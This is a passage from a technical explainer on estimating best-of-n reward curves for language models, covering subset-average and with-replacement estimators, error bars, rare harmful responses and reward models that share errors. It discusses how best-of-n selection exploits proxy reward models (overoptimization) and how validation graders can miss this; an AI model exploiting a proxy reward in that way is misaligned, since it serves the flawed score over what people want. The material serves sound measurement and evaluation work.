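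A single number for this concentration is the *effective number of responses*, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. If k responses each have weight 1/k, the squares add up to 1/k and the effective number is k. For weights that shrink by a constant factor, the squares form a geometric series too:

p² + p²(1−p)² + p²(1−p)⁴ + … = p² / (1 − (1−p)²) = p/(2−p).

The effective number is the reciprocal, (2−p)/p, which is

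2N/n − 1.

The sum of the squared weights can also be computed exactly, because it is the probability that two sets of n responses drawn at random from the pool have the same winner. Two sets that share c responses have 2n − c distinct members, and they have the same winner exactly when the best of these members is one of the c shared ones. This has probability c/(2n − c), and averaging it over the distribution of c gives the exact sum.

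| n | Weight of the top response | Separate groups, N/n | 2N/n − 1 | Exact effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.001 | 1,024 | 2,047 | 1,919 |
| 64 | 0.008 | 128 | 255 | 253 |
| 1,024 | 0.125 | 8 | 15 | 15.0 |
| 4,096 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 8,192 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Effective number of responses in a pool of N = 8,192*

The short formula is too high at small n, where the weight spreads over so many ranks that the shrinking factor changes across them. At n = 1 it gives 2N − 1 instead of N. For large pools, subtracting a further N/n² removes nearly all of the error and gives 1,919 at n = 8 and 253 at n = 64. Even for the pool of six, the short formula is fairly accurate at larger n. It gives 3, 2, 1.4 and 1 for n = 3 to 6, and the exact values are 2.74, 1.92, 1.38 and 1.

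At large n, the number of responses that decide the estimate depends only on the ratio of n to N. If n is an eighth of the pool, about 15 responses decide it, whether the pool holds 800 responses or 8 million. The number of sets in the average doesn't indicate its precision. With N = 1,000 and n = 500, the estimate averages the winners of 2.7 × 10²⁹⁹ sets, but its effective sample size is about 3.

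The same concentration appears in the experiments of Schweisthal and colleagues, who stored 512 responses for each of 3,973 school mathematics questions. In one analysis they used the true reward of one randomly chosen response per question and weighted it by the response's rank in its pool. By the formula, a pool of 512 is worth 3 responses at n = 256, so the 3,973 randomly chosen responses together should be worth about 3,973 × 3/512, or 23, at n = 256 and about 8 at n = 512. The measured figures were about 25 and 10. At n = 512 only half a percent of the questions had any weight, because a response counts there only if it has the top score in its pool.

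### What averaging over subsets gains

To turn the effective number into a variance, we need a model of the noise. We assume that responses near the top of the proxy ranking are about equally good on average, and that each one's true reward varies around this average with variance σ², independently of its rank. This assumption is reasonable when n is large. In the example with N = 8,192 and n = 1,024, the 35 responses that matter are all in the top 0.43 percent of the ranking. Average quality should vary little within such a small part of the ranking, though individual answers may still be right or wrong.

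The variance of the estimate is then σ² divided by the effective number. On the earlier prompt, the winner is right 60 percent of the time, so σ² = 0.24. With a pool of 8,192, the standard error is 0.03 at n = 64, 0.13 at n = 1,024, 0.28 at n = 4,096 and 0.49 at n = 8,192. The last figure is the error of a single best-of-n run, because the estimate at n = N is based on only one run.

Cutting the pool into N/n groups would give σ²n/N. The table shows that averaging over all subsets is worth nearly twice as many responses as there are groups, and the bounds show that it can't be worth more. Two sets that share one response have the same winner with probability 1/(2n−1), so ζ₁ = σ²/(2n−1). The lower bound is then

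σ²n² / (N(2n−1)),

which is n/(2n−1) times the variance from separate groups. That factor is always a little above one half. So under this kind of noise, averaging over subsets at best halves the variance, the same gain as doubling the pool and cutting it up. If average quality does change steeply within the top slice, the gain can be larger or smaller.

The larger saving comes from using the same responses at every n. Suppose we want every point on the curve from n = 1 to n = 1,000 to be as precise as 100 independent runs. The naive method needs about 50 million responses per prompt. Splitting one pool of 100,000 responses into groups of n, separately for each n, gives at least 100 groups at every n and uses 500 times fewer responses. Averaging over all subsets of size n instead halves the pool needed, to about 50,500.

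This also qualifies the smaller figure of 1,000 responses per prompt, because at n = 1,000 a pool of that size contains only one run per prompt, not a hundred.

No other unbiased estimator would avoid the problem, because none has a lower variance than the U-statistic, as *On Differentially Private U Statistics* notes. Reducing the variance further requires accepting some bias, which is sometimes worth it. In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) tested three estimators of the best score among n attempts at tuning a model. In simulated pools of 30 scores, the unbiased estimator had the highest variance, by a margin that grew with n, and the biased with-replacement estimator had the lowest mean squared error.

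They then ran 100 tuning attempts for each of two text classifiers, one of which was better at every n. From these they drew many pools of 15 to 30 attempts and compared the two classifiers at n = N. The unbiased estimator, which at n = N is just the best score in each pool, ranked the worse classifier higher more often than either of the two biased estimators did.

### One response in the pool of six

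In the previous section's pool of six, the whole decline after n = 2 came from the top-ranked response, whose true reward was only 1. Now suppose its true reward were 6 and nothing else changed.

| n | Weight of the top response | Estimate if its true reward is 1 | Estimate if its true reward is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 2.17 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2/6 | 2.80 | 4.47 |
| 3 | 3/6 | 2.70 | 5.20 |
| 4 | 4/6 | 2.27 | 5.60 |
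| 5 | 5/6 | 1.67 | 5.83 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.00 | 6.00 |

If the top-scoring response's reward were 5 higher, the peak would disappear and the curve would rise all the way. Each estimate would rise by 5 times that response's weight, so by 0.83 at n = 1 and by 5 at n = 6. From one pool, we can't tell whether the model's top-scoring responses are usually poor or this one happened to be.

Large pools behave the same way at the same ratio of n to N. In a pool of 8,192 with rewards of 0 and 1, changing the top response from right to wrong lowers the estimate by n/8,192, which is 0.001 at n = 8, 0.125 at n = 1,024 and 0.5 at n = 4,096. On the usual plot, with n on a logarithmic scale, this change is invisible at small n but bends the curve down more and more steeply as n grows, much as overoptimization would.

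### Why a wrong curve looks smooth

Subset averaging produces a smooth curve even when the estimates are noisy, because the estimates at n and n + 1 are averages of the same true rewards with almost the same weights. If one is too high, the other is too high by almost the same amount. With fresh responses for every n, the curve would be jagged and a reader would see the noise.

With noise in the true reward at a given rank, the covariance between two estimates from one pool is σ² times the sum of the products of their weights. The geometric approximation then gives the correlation between their errors. For n and n′ both well below N it is about

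2√(n n′) / (n + n′),

which depends only on the ratio of the two sizes. If one is double the other, the correlation is 0.94. In the pool of 8,192, the correlation is above 0.999 between n = 1,024 and n = 1,100, 0.93 between 1,024 and 2,048, 0.75 between 1,024 and 4,096, and still 0.46 between 64 and 1,024.

The correlation also helps, because errors that two points share cancel when we subtract one from the other. On the prompt where the winner is right 60 percent of the time, the difference between the estimates at n = 1,024 and n = 2,048 has a standard error of about 0.08. If the two estimates had the same variances but independent errors, it would be 0.22. So with one pool, we can estimate the change between neighbouring values of n more precisely than the level at either.

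A smooth curve can still be imprecise. At large n, a run of twenty points that each lie slightly below the last may come from only one or two responses, in which case it isn't twenty independent pieces of evidence for a decline.

### Averaging over prompts

The remedy for a noisy pool is usually more prompts. The two-part variance for independent runs still applies, with a new within-prompt part V in place of W/m:

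variance = (B + V) / P.

B is again the variance between prompts, and V is the average over prompts of the variance we just derived. For noise of the kind described above, V equals W divided by the effective number of responses, where W is the variance of one run. V changes far more with n than B does, because the effective number falls from N to 1 as n increases.

Miller's example has B = 1/12 and W = 1/6. Suppose for illustration that these values hold at every n and that we have 100 prompts with 8,192 responses each.

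| n | Within-prompt variance V | Standard error of the curve | Share of the variance due to the pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.0007 | 0.029 | 1% |
| 1,024 | 0.011 | 0.031 | 12% |
| 4,096 | 0.056 | 0.037 | 40% |
| 8,192 | 0.167 | 0.050 | 67% |

Up to about n = 1,000, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts, so a larger pool would hardly help. Beyond that, most of the uncertainty comes from which few top responses happened to be sampled. Even at n = N, the standard error is less than twice its value at n = 64, because each of the hundred pools contributes its own top response.

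Schweisthal and colleagues measured this effect in a simulation of 4,096 prompts, using a related estimator that needs only one true reward per prompt. At n = 256, the variance was 33.5 percent higher with a pool of 256 responses than with an unlimited pool, and 1.9 percent higher with a pool of 4,096.

A hard prompt lowers the estimate at every n, so that part of B cancels when we compare two points to see whether the curve falls between them. Miller makes the same point about comparing two models on the same questions. In an example where the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, using the difference on each question cuts the variance by a third. Scores at two values of n on the same prompts will often be more strongly correlated than scores from two different models.

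The pool noise does not cancel as fully. In the example above, the difference between n = 1,024 and n = 4,096 has a standard error of 0.017 from the pools alone, even if every prompt's curve has the same shape. A fall of 0.03 between those points would be less than two standard errors. So a pool large enough to measure the curve's level can still be too small to show whether the curve declines.

### Error bars from whole prompts

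The simplest error bar doesn't require the ζ values. We compute the estimate at a given n separately for each prompt, take the standard deviation of these P estimates, and divide by √P. Shah and Li show that this covers both parts of the variance, since the per-prompt estimates vary with both the prompt and its pool. It works at any n up to N.

We can estimate the variance of the best-of-n estimate without bias from one prompt's pool of N responses only when n is at most N/2. The variance is the expected square of the estimate minus the square of the expected reward. To estimate the second term without bias, we multiply the winners' rewards from two non-overlapping sets of n responses, so we need 2n responses. *On Variance Estimation of Random Forests with Infinite-Order U-statistics* (2022) studies the same problem for another method that averages over subsets, and its variance estimate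 is a U-statistic of order 2n for the same reason.

The standard deviation over prompts is enough to estimate the uncertainty at one point of the curve. For a quantity that depends on many points, such as the position of the peak, the bootstrap is more convenient. It imitates a new experiment by resampling the existing data, in this case whole prompts, each with its full curve.

```
bootstrap(curves, repeats):
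    P = number of prompts
    for b = 1 to repeats:
        draw P prompts at random, allowing repeats
        result[b] = average of their curves, at every n
    return result
```

The per-prompt curves need computing only once, so a few thousand repeats take very little computation. At each n, the middle 95 percent of the results gives an approximate 95 percent interval, called the percentile interval. We can also measure other features of each resampled curve, such as where it peaks or how far it falls by n = N. Because we resample each prompt's whole curve, the resampled curves keep the real curve's correlation between neighbouring n. Drawing new prompts separately for each n would destroy this correlation. Schweisthal and colleagues preserve it by multiplying each prompt's deviation from the average by a random number, using the same number for that prompt at every n. They need the correlation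 for bounds that hold at all n at once, which is a stricter requirement than an interval at each point.

Resampling single responses would repeat the mistake that Miller warned of, and can make the standard error far too small. In the example with 100 prompts, the effective number at n = 64 is 253 per prompt, or 25,300 in all. Treating these as independent observations would give a standard error of 0.003, when the true one is 0.029. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of misbehaviour in language models, gives the rule as resampling clusters, never rows. For one set of results, its researchers had kept only the overall rate for 670 responses to 52 prompts, so they couldn't resample. They instead computed the interval as if there had been 52 observations, which makes it about three and a half times as wide as one based on 670.

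Sometimes prompts come in groups, such as several questions about one passage or one question in ten languages. We should then resample whole groups. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a standard error of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 when allowing for the shared passages. Shah and Li add that if we draw several pools for the same prompt, we should average them first and count the prompt once.

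The percentile interval is unreliable with few prompts. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) simulated it for right-or-wrong scores and found that, with fewer than 50 observations and a success rate of 80 percent or more, nominal 95 percent intervals routinely contained the true rate less than 95 percent of the time. Adding one made-up success and one made-up failure to the data fixed this. The correction applies directly to the curve at n = N, where each prompt contributes a single right or wrong answer.

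Shah and Li also take a bound from another result of Hoeffding's, which holds at every P for any reward with a known range. With rewards between 0 and 1, the 95 percent interval extends √(log(40)/(2P)) on either side of the estimate, or 0.136 for 100 prompts. That is wider than the 0.098 from the standard error at n = N in the example above, but it needs no approximation.

All of these error bars measure how much the estimate would change with other prompts and other pools of the same size. They can be too short where the outcome depends on responses so rare that few pools, if any, contain one.

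## What happens as n approaches N

The subset-average estimator stays unbiased up to n = N. At n = N, the only subset is the whole pool, so the estimate for a prompt is the true reward of its top-scoring response. The pool is itself a fresh run of best-of-N, so this estimate is unbiased, though noisy because it uses the reward of only one response.

The same reading applies to published figures at n = N. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, trained a small mathematics model with a standard method and with a variant that puts more weight on hard questions, then measured pass@n from 256 answers per question. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, the variant's pass@256 was 70.0 percent (21 questions), against 63.3 percent (19 questions) for the standard method. On the 2025 questions, the standard method led 17 to 16. Thrampoulidis and colleagues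 interpret the variant's gains at large n as a sign that it explores more widely, but a difference of a few questions, with one run each, is weak evidence for that.

If a best-of-n curve is biased, the cause is either an estimator other than the subset average or a later step. One such step is taking the highest point of a noisy curve when trying to locate the peak. Another is taking logarithms. If half of all pools give an estimate of 0.5 and the other half give 1, the average is 0.75, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.71. The most common cause, though, is an estimator that is easy to mistake for the subset average.

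### Drawing from the pool with repeats

Instead of using the rank weights, a programmer may prefer to draw n responses from the pool at random, record the winner's true reward, and average the results over a few thousand draws. This average converges to the subset average if each response can appear only once in a draw, and to the *with-replacement estimator* if responses can repeat. In Python, `random.sample` rules out repeats, while `random.choices` allows them, as does NumPy's `choice` by default.

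This estimator has an exact formula too. The winner of a draw is at rank i or below if all n picks land on the lowest i ranks, which has probability (i/N)ⁿ. The weight of rank i is therefore

(i/N)ⁿ − ((i−1)/N)ⁿ.

*Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) derives the same formula by taking the limit of infinite resampling from a fixed set of scores. The formula treats the pool as everything the model could produce. At n = N, it gives the top response weight 1 − (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, about 0.63 for any large pool, whereas the subset average gives that response weight 1.

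For the pool of six, with proxy rewards 1 to 6 and true rewards 0, 1, 2, 4, 5 and 1, the two estimators compare as follows.

| n | Proxy, subset average | Proxy, with replacement | True reward, subset average | True reward, with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 4.67 | 4.47 | 2.80 | 2.69 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 4.96 | 2.70 | 2.73 |
| 4 | 5.60 | 5.24 | 2.27 | 2.59 |
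| 5 | 5.83 | 5.43 | 1.67 | 2.41 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 5.56 | 1.00 | 2.22 |

Sampling with replacement gives a lower proxy estimate than the subset average at every n above 1. With this method, true reward peaks at n = 3 instead of n = 2, and it falls by 0.51 instead of 1.80 between the peak and n = 6.

The reason is that a draw with repeats contains fewer than n different responses. If it contains d different ones, every set of d is equally likely, so the draw is equivalent to a best-of-d draw without repeats. The with-replacement estimate at n is therefore a weighted average of the subset averages at sizes 1 to n. Six draws from a pool of six contain 3.99 different responses on average, and the with-replacement estimates at n = 6 (5.56 and 2.22) are close to the subset averages at n = 4 (5.60 and 2.27).

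In a large pool, n draws contain about N(1 − e^(−n/N)) different responses.

| n as a share of N | Different responses as a share of n |
|---|---|
| 1/100 | 99.5% |
| 1/10 | 95% |
| 1/4 | 88% |
| 1/2 | 79% |
| 1 | 63% |

A with-replacement curve is roughly the correct curve shifted to the right. With a pool of 1,000, the point at n = 1,000 corresponds to n = 632, give or take about 10, on the correct curve. Below n = N/10, the shift is too small to matter. Near n = N, it matters a great deal if the true reward is falling there, because the estimate is then too high. Before the peak, the estimate is too low. As a result, overoptimization appears to start later than it does and looks milder than it is.

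### Why the proxy curve comes out too low

Tang and colleagues proved that the with-replacement estimate of an expected maximum never exceeds the subset average, whatever the pool. Since the subset average is unbiased, the with-replacement estimate must be too low on average. Their proof compares how much weight each estimator gives to the lowest k ranks. For the subset average this is C(k, n)/C(N, n), and with replacement it is (k/N)ⁿ. For k of at least n, the first is the second multiplied by

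(1 − i/k) / (1 − i/N) for each i from 1 to n − 1,

and all of these factors are below one when k is less than N. For k below n, the subset average gives the lowest k ranks no weight at all. Either way, the with-replacement estimator puts more weight on the bottom of the ranking, wherever we draw the line. Proxy rewards rise with rank, so its proxy estimate must be lower, unless n is 1 or all the scores in the pool are equal. True rewards need not rise with rank, so for them the error can go either way.

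For pass@n, the with-replacement estimate is 1 − (1 − p̂)ⁿ, the formula that Chen and colleagues warned against, where p̂ is the fraction of right answers in the pool. The estimate is biased downward because this function is concave, rising steeply at first and then flattening. If a model solves a problem 10 percent of the time and N = n = 10, the true pass@10 is 0.65. The estimate is also 0.65 when the pool has exactly one right answer, but it is 0 when the pool has none and 0.89 when it has two. Having one right answer too few therefore lowers the estimate by 0.65, while having one too many raises it by only 0.24. The average estimate over all possible pools is 0.49.

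The bias depends on the pool size. With N = 200, the average estimate for the same problem is 0.64. Two teams testing the same model with pools of 10 and 200 would therefore publish different scores even if neither drew an unlucky sample, which is why Chen and colleagues insist on the unbiased formula when comparing results from different pool sizes.

### When a little bias is worth accepting

The with-replacement estimator entered language research through the tuning of model settings, or *hyperparameter* search. *Show Your Work* (2019) proposed reporting the expected best score as a function of the number of tries, and the natural way to estimate it was to sample with replacement. Tang and colleagues showed that this estimate is biased. Dodge, who had also worked on *Show Your Work*, and colleagues replied a year later that the bias was worth accepting.

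Dodge and colleagues derive all their estimators by counting the ways to pick n scores that all lie among the lowest k. Counting ordered picks with repeats gives the with-replacement estimator, and ruling out repeats gives the subset average, whether or not order counts. Counting unordered picks with repeats gives a third estimator, and they prove that its downward bias is at least as large as the with-replacement estimator's. On the pool of six at n = 6 it gives 5.29 for the proxy and 2.50 for the true reward, so it shows even less of the fall. The third estimator had the lowest variance in their simulations, but they recommend the with-replacement estimator for its lower mean squared error (variance plus squared bias). With 100 scores the three curves looked much the same.

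Tang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from similar data. They fitted smooth distributions to real tuning results, so they knew the true answer, and drew thousands of simulated pools from them. With pools of 25, the average with-replacement estimate ranked two document classifiers in the wrong order from n = 20 to n = 25.

I think both are right, because Dodge and colleagues consider the likely error from a single pool, while Tang and colleagues consider the average over many pools. Averaging reduces variance but not bias. A best-of-n curve is an average over prompts, so our situation is usually the one Tang and colleagues consider. In the example with a 10 percent success rate and N = n = 10, the balance between variance and bias changes quickly as we average over more prompts. The table gives the root mean squared error, assuming for simplicity that every prompt has the same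 success rate.

| Prompts | Subset average | With replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.477 | 0.408 |
| 4 | 0.238 | 0.246 |
| 100 | 0.048 | 0.162 |

With one prompt, the biased with-replacement estimate is more accurate. The unbiased estimate is slightly more accurate with four prompts and more than three times as accurate with a hundred. Adding prompts cannot reduce the with-replacement error below its bias of 0.158. A researcher with only a few prompts might still reasonably choose the with-replacement estimate, but should expect it to understate any fall in true reward.

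Tang and colleagues also tested the bootstrap within a single pool, which estimates error bars by resampling the pool's scores with replacement. With pools of 50, the 95 percent intervals contained the true value only about 70 percent of the time by n = 20. Resampling can never produce a score above the pool's best, whereas a fresh pool of the same size would contain a higher score half the time. Resampling whole prompts, each with its finished curve, avoids this problem because it doesn't resample the scores within a pool.

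Thrampoulidis and colleagues give a different argument for bias, based on training. To train a model for pass@n, we can multiply the ordinary update for a prompt by the probability that n − 1 other attempts would all fail. The update is then large where one more right answer would help and small where the model would succeed anyway. We have to estimate that probability from the pool. The unbiased estimate counts subsets, and it is zero whenever the pool contains fewer than n − 1 wrong answers. Suppose that N = 16, n = 15, and the model gets 3 of its 16 answers right. The pool has 13 wrong answers, one fewer than the formula requires, so the update is zero even though most of the model's attempts still fail. The biased estimate is (13/16)¹⁴, or 0.055, so the model still learns something from the prompt. The biased estimate also works when n is larger than N, and the two estimates are nearly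 equal when N is much larger than n.

Their experiments provide little evidence about that extreme case. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on sums of the form a × b + c × d, with eight responses per prompt. The unbiased weights did better in training for pass@2, and the biased weights did better in training for pass@3 when tested at n = 4 or more. At n = 3 the unbiased weight becomes zero only for prompts that the model nearly always gets right, so the higher variance of the unbiased weights may explain the biased weights' advantage just as well. They suggest both the zero weights and the higher variance as explanations.

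Walder and Karkhanis have clearer evidence that training at n = N is difficult. They gave a 9-billion-parameter model 16 attempts at each mathematics problem. A method that can only target n = N reached a pass@16 of 44.8 percent, and their own method with a target of n = 8 reached 48.4 percent. They attribute the gap to variance, and they addressed it by targeting a smaller n while keeping the estimate unbiased.

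None of this applies to measuring a curve. A zero can stop the model from learning from a prompt during training, but in measurement a zero or a one is a legitimate result for one prompt, and the other prompts balance it. Thrampoulidis and colleagues report their own competition results with the unbiased formula.

A result by Shah and Li on noisy judges suggests that requiring an unbiased estimate greatly increases error mainly when n is very close to N. In their setting, a judge scores every response several times, and the estimator must use some of the scores to select a winner and the rest to grade it. With two equally good responses and 99 of each one's 100 scores used for selection, even the best unbiased estimate has about 3.2 times the mean squared error of a simple biased one. If selection uses a fixed share of the scores, such as half, the unbiased estimate's error shrinks as fast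 as the biased one's as the number of scores grows.

### Rare responses and skewed estimates

An unbiased estimate equals the true value on average over all possible pools, but not necessarily in a typical pool. Tang and colleagues measured how often the with-replacement estimate fell below the true value, and assumed that an unbiased estimator would do so half the time. Near n = N, this assumption often fails because overestimates and underestimates aren't equally common.

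Suppose that one response in 2,000 is of a type that the proxy ranks above everything else and that is worthless, with a true reward of 0. Every other response has a true reward of 1. The true best-of-n reward is then the probability that none of the n responses is of this type. That is 0.88 at n = 250 and 0.61 at n = 1,000. From a pool of 1,000 we would get these estimates:

| Worthless responses in the pool | Share of pools | Estimate at n = 250 | Estimate at n = 1,000 |
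|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 or more | 9% | 0.56 or less | 0 |
| Average over all pools | | 0.88 | 0.61 |

The averages are exactly right, but a researcher with one pool will most likely see a flat curve at 1, with no sign in the pool that the true curve falls by almost 40 percent. The with-replacement estimator can't account for a type missing from the pool either, and it understates the fall in pools that contain the type, so its average at n = 1,000 is 0.73.

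A type with probability 1/N is missing from about 37 percent of pools, because (1 − 1/N)ᴺ is close to 1/e. It is missing from more than half if its probability is below about 0.69/N. When a harmful type is this rare, the unbiased estimate is too high in most pools and far too low in the rest. When an excellent type is this rare and the proxy recognises it, the estimate is too low in most pools.

Averaging over prompts helps if the type occurs on most of them. In the example, about 39 of 100 prompts would have at least one worthless response in their pools, so the average curve would fall about as much as it should. Types that are rare compared with all N × P responses in the experiment remain a risk. With 100 prompts and 1,000 responses each, a type that occurs once in 200,000 responses would be missing from 61 percent of experiments. Best-of-1,000 would pick it only 0.5 percent of the time,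 so we can ignore it if its reward is 0, but not if it recommends a lethal dose of a drug. The error bars won't reflect this risk, because the spread between prompts can't include the effect of a response that nobody sampled.

If none of M independent responses is of some type, the probability of that type is below about 3/M with 95 percent confidence. So even if none of 100,000 responses is harmful, best-of-1,000 could still pick a harmful one up to about 3 percent of the time.

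### Beyond the pool

Kolmogorov's theorem rules out an unbiased estimator for n above N. When rewards are 0 or 1, there is a short proof, shown here for estimating pass@2 from a pool of one response. Any estimator returns some number a if the response is right and some number b if it is wrong. If the model is right with probability p, the expected estimate is ap + b(1 − p), a straight line in p. The target is 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p², a parabola. A line can meet a parabola in at most two points, so the estimate is biased for all but at most two values of p.

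With N responses, the probability of any particular sequence of right and wrong answers is a product of N factors, each either p or 1 − p. The expected value of any estimator is a weighted sum of these products, so it is a polynomial in p of degree at most N. Pass@n is a polynomial of degree n. An unbiased estimator's expected value would have to equal pass@n for every p between 0 and 1, so the two polynomials would have to be the same. They can't be if n is larger than N, so no unbiased estimator exists in that case. Shah and Li use the same argument to find how many judge scores an unbiased evaluation needs.

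For n above N, the with-replacement formula still gives a value, but as n grows that value only approaches the reward of the top response in the pool, because no draw can contain more than N different responses. To estimate what new samples would add, we have to assume something about responses we haven't seen.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, do this for pass@k. They estimate how often a model will succeed given, say, 1,000 attempts when the budget allows only a few dozen per problem. This matters for safety as well as ability, because a model that refuses a harmful request a hundred times may comply on the next try. They stored 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems, drawn from programming contests, mathematics and a set of harmful requests, then made forecasts from small samples of these attempts and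 checked them against the full 10,000.

The usual method computes pass@k for every k that the pool is large enough for, plots the results on logarithmic axes and extends a straight line through them. Kazdan and colleagues object that the points are not independent. For one problem, the estimates at every k are calculated from the same count of right answers, so a hundred points can contain no more information than that one count. The points also differ in precision, and the true curve may not be straight, especially at small k. In their tests, the extended line often predicted pass rates above 100 percent.

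An alternative is to model how difficulty varies between problems. Each problem has its own success probability p, and if we knew how these probabilities were distributed, we could compute pass@k for any k as the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An earlier method estimated p for each problem, sorted the estimates into bins and fitted a curve to the bins. Kazdan and colleagues found that this consistently underestimates pass@k at large k. They instead assume that the probabilities follow a *beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They choose the α and β that make the observed counts of successes most likely, without binning or estimating p for each problem. This also works when problems have had different numbers of attempts, so they give the next attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far.

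On all three benchmarks, the forecasts by Kazdan and colleagues were the closest to the figures from 10,000 attempts, and their errors shrank as the budget grew. However, the rival methods differed in how they allocated attempts as well as in how they made forecasts, since they divided attempts equally among the problems. Kazdan and colleagues say it is hard to tell from the real data how much their new allocation contributed. In simulations, it helped most when a few very hard problems were mixed with many easy ones.

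The forecasts assume that attempts are independent, with a fixed chance of success each time, which rules out systems that learn from failed attempts. They also assume that problem difficulties follow a beta distribution. If they don't, the forecast converges to the wrong value even with unlimited data. For large k, the share of problems still unsolved shrinks roughly like 1/k^α, so the forecast depends heavily on α, which describes how many problems are nearly impossible. Ten times as many attempts divide the unsolved share by about 3.2 if α is 0.5, but only by 2 if α is 0.3. A beta distribution also gives every problem some chance of success, so the forecast always climbs towards 100 percent and will eventually be too high if a few problems have a wrong answer key. The tests could not check forecasts this far out, because 10,000 attempts are too few to detect a success probability much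 below one in 10,000.

Extending a true-reward curve past N is even harder when an imperfect proxy picks the winner. For pass@k, we know in advance that every correct answer is worth 1, even if we haven't sampled it. In best-of-n, the winner of n fresh responses has a higher proxy score than everything in a pool of N with probability n/(n + N), since the best of all n + N responses is equally likely to be any of them. This probability is one half at n = N and 91 percent at n = 10N. We have no true reward for any response that scores so high, and proxies tend to go wrong at the top of the ranking.

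## When true rewards are few or noisy

The subset average needs a true reward for every response that carries weight. For 100 prompts with 1,000 responses each, that can mean 100,000 grades. If we only want the curve from n = 125 upwards, 3,500 grades are enough, because the top 35 responses in each pool have at least 99 percent of the weight. With rewards between 0 and 1, leaving out the rest changes the estimate by at most about 0.01. But the curve may peak at a smaller n, where the weight spreads over hundreds of responses, and even 3,500 careful human judgements are expensive.

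One option is to use a model as the grader, and another is to grade only one response per prompt. Model graders are also noisy, which causes a separate problem if the same scores are used both to choose the winner and to grade it.

### A second reward model as the grader

The second reward model that OpenAI trained for *WebGPT* is a grader of this kind. If it scores one answer d points above another, people should prefer the higher-scoring answer with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which is 73 percent for a one-point difference. The rise of the validation curve from n = 1 to n = 64 therefore predicts how often people will prefer a best-of-64 answer to an ordinary one. In OpenAI's human comparisons, people preferred the best-of-64 answer 68 percent of the time, which corresponds to a rise of 0.75 points.

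The forecasts were good up to n = 64, but there is reason to doubt them at much larger n because the two models share some of their errors. Training on separate comparisons makes the accidental errors different, so if the first model overrates an answer because of a quirk in its training examples, the second is unlikely to do the same. But both models learned from the same kind of raters, with the same tastes and blind spots, and they probably had a similar starting point, since OpenAI built its reward models on GPT-3. Best-of-n selects for every error that raises the first model's score, and the second model's scores won't reveal the errors they share.

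A small calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose that true reward is normally distributed with variance 1. Each reward model's score is the true reward plus a shared error with variance 0.25 and an error of its own with variance 0.25. The winner's expected rewards are then:

| n | Proxy reward | Validation reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.26 | 1.05 | 0.84 |
| 64 | 2.87 | 2.39 | 1.91 |
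| 1,000 | 3.97 | 3.31 | 2.65 |

The validation model removes half of the proxy's exaggeration. The other half grows with n, from 0.21 at n = 4 to 0.66 at n = 1,000. With normal errors, the true curve still rises. But if both models reward length well past the point where it helps, the validation curve can keep rising after the true curve has turned down, and we would miss the peak.

Reward models also share errors when they start from the same network. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five copies of a language model from scratch, differing only in random seed, and turned each copy into five reward models. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. When one of them picked the best of n responses, reward models from the same copy rated its picks noticeably higher than reward models from other copies did. Larger reward models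 had the same problem. Two reward models from different copies picked different winners from the same 16 responses more than half the time.

We can look for this kind of overrating by training two reward models on separate data, selecting responses with one, and measuring the gap between their scores. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes such a test for reinforcement learning, where the two scores agreed at first, but the second model's score later fell below the first's. The n at which a gap appears depends on the data. In *Dataset Featurization* (2025), it appeared only at the higher values of n on one set of human preferences, and from about 4 responses on another. The size of the gap also depends on the type of reward model. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) reports a much smaller gap, even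 at n = 256, for models that combine a few readable features using only 14 trained coefficients.

A gap shows that the first model overrates its picks, but the model may overrate them even when there is no gap, because the two models can share errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such cases, including one in which all their reward models for a helpful assistant overrated answers in a formulaic format. They also suspected that their large grading model shared errors with the small ones, since it had learned from the same data, so they added a judge from a different model family that had not been trained on those data.

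Copying this precaution is sensible, as is comparing the stand-in with human judgments at the largest n that matters, because a good match at n = 64 is weak evidence of a good match at n = 1,000. Human judgments are also imperfect. Gao and colleagues point out that raters sometimes choose an answer that only appears to match what they want, and best-of-n can favor such answers too.

### One true reward per prompt

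We often already have a few true rewards. For example, a company may have logged each user's question, the one answer the user saw, and whether the user found it helpful. Schweisthal and colleagues estimate the best-of-n curve by combining such a log, which gives one true reward per prompt, with a pool of ungraded responses.

This method gives more weight to the logged responses that best-of-n would favour. Let F be the share of the model's responses to the prompt that score lower than the logged one. As in the KL calculation, best-of-n returns this response nFⁿ⁻¹ times as often as the plain model does. Multiplying each logged reward by this weight and averaging over prompts gives the best-of-n reward.

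| Share scoring lower, F | Weight at n = 8 | Weight at n = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 3.83 | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 7.46 | 19.7 |
| 0.999 | 7.94 | 198 |

If responses can tie, let G be the share of those that score no higher than the logged one. The weight is then (Gⁿ − Fⁿ)/(G − F).

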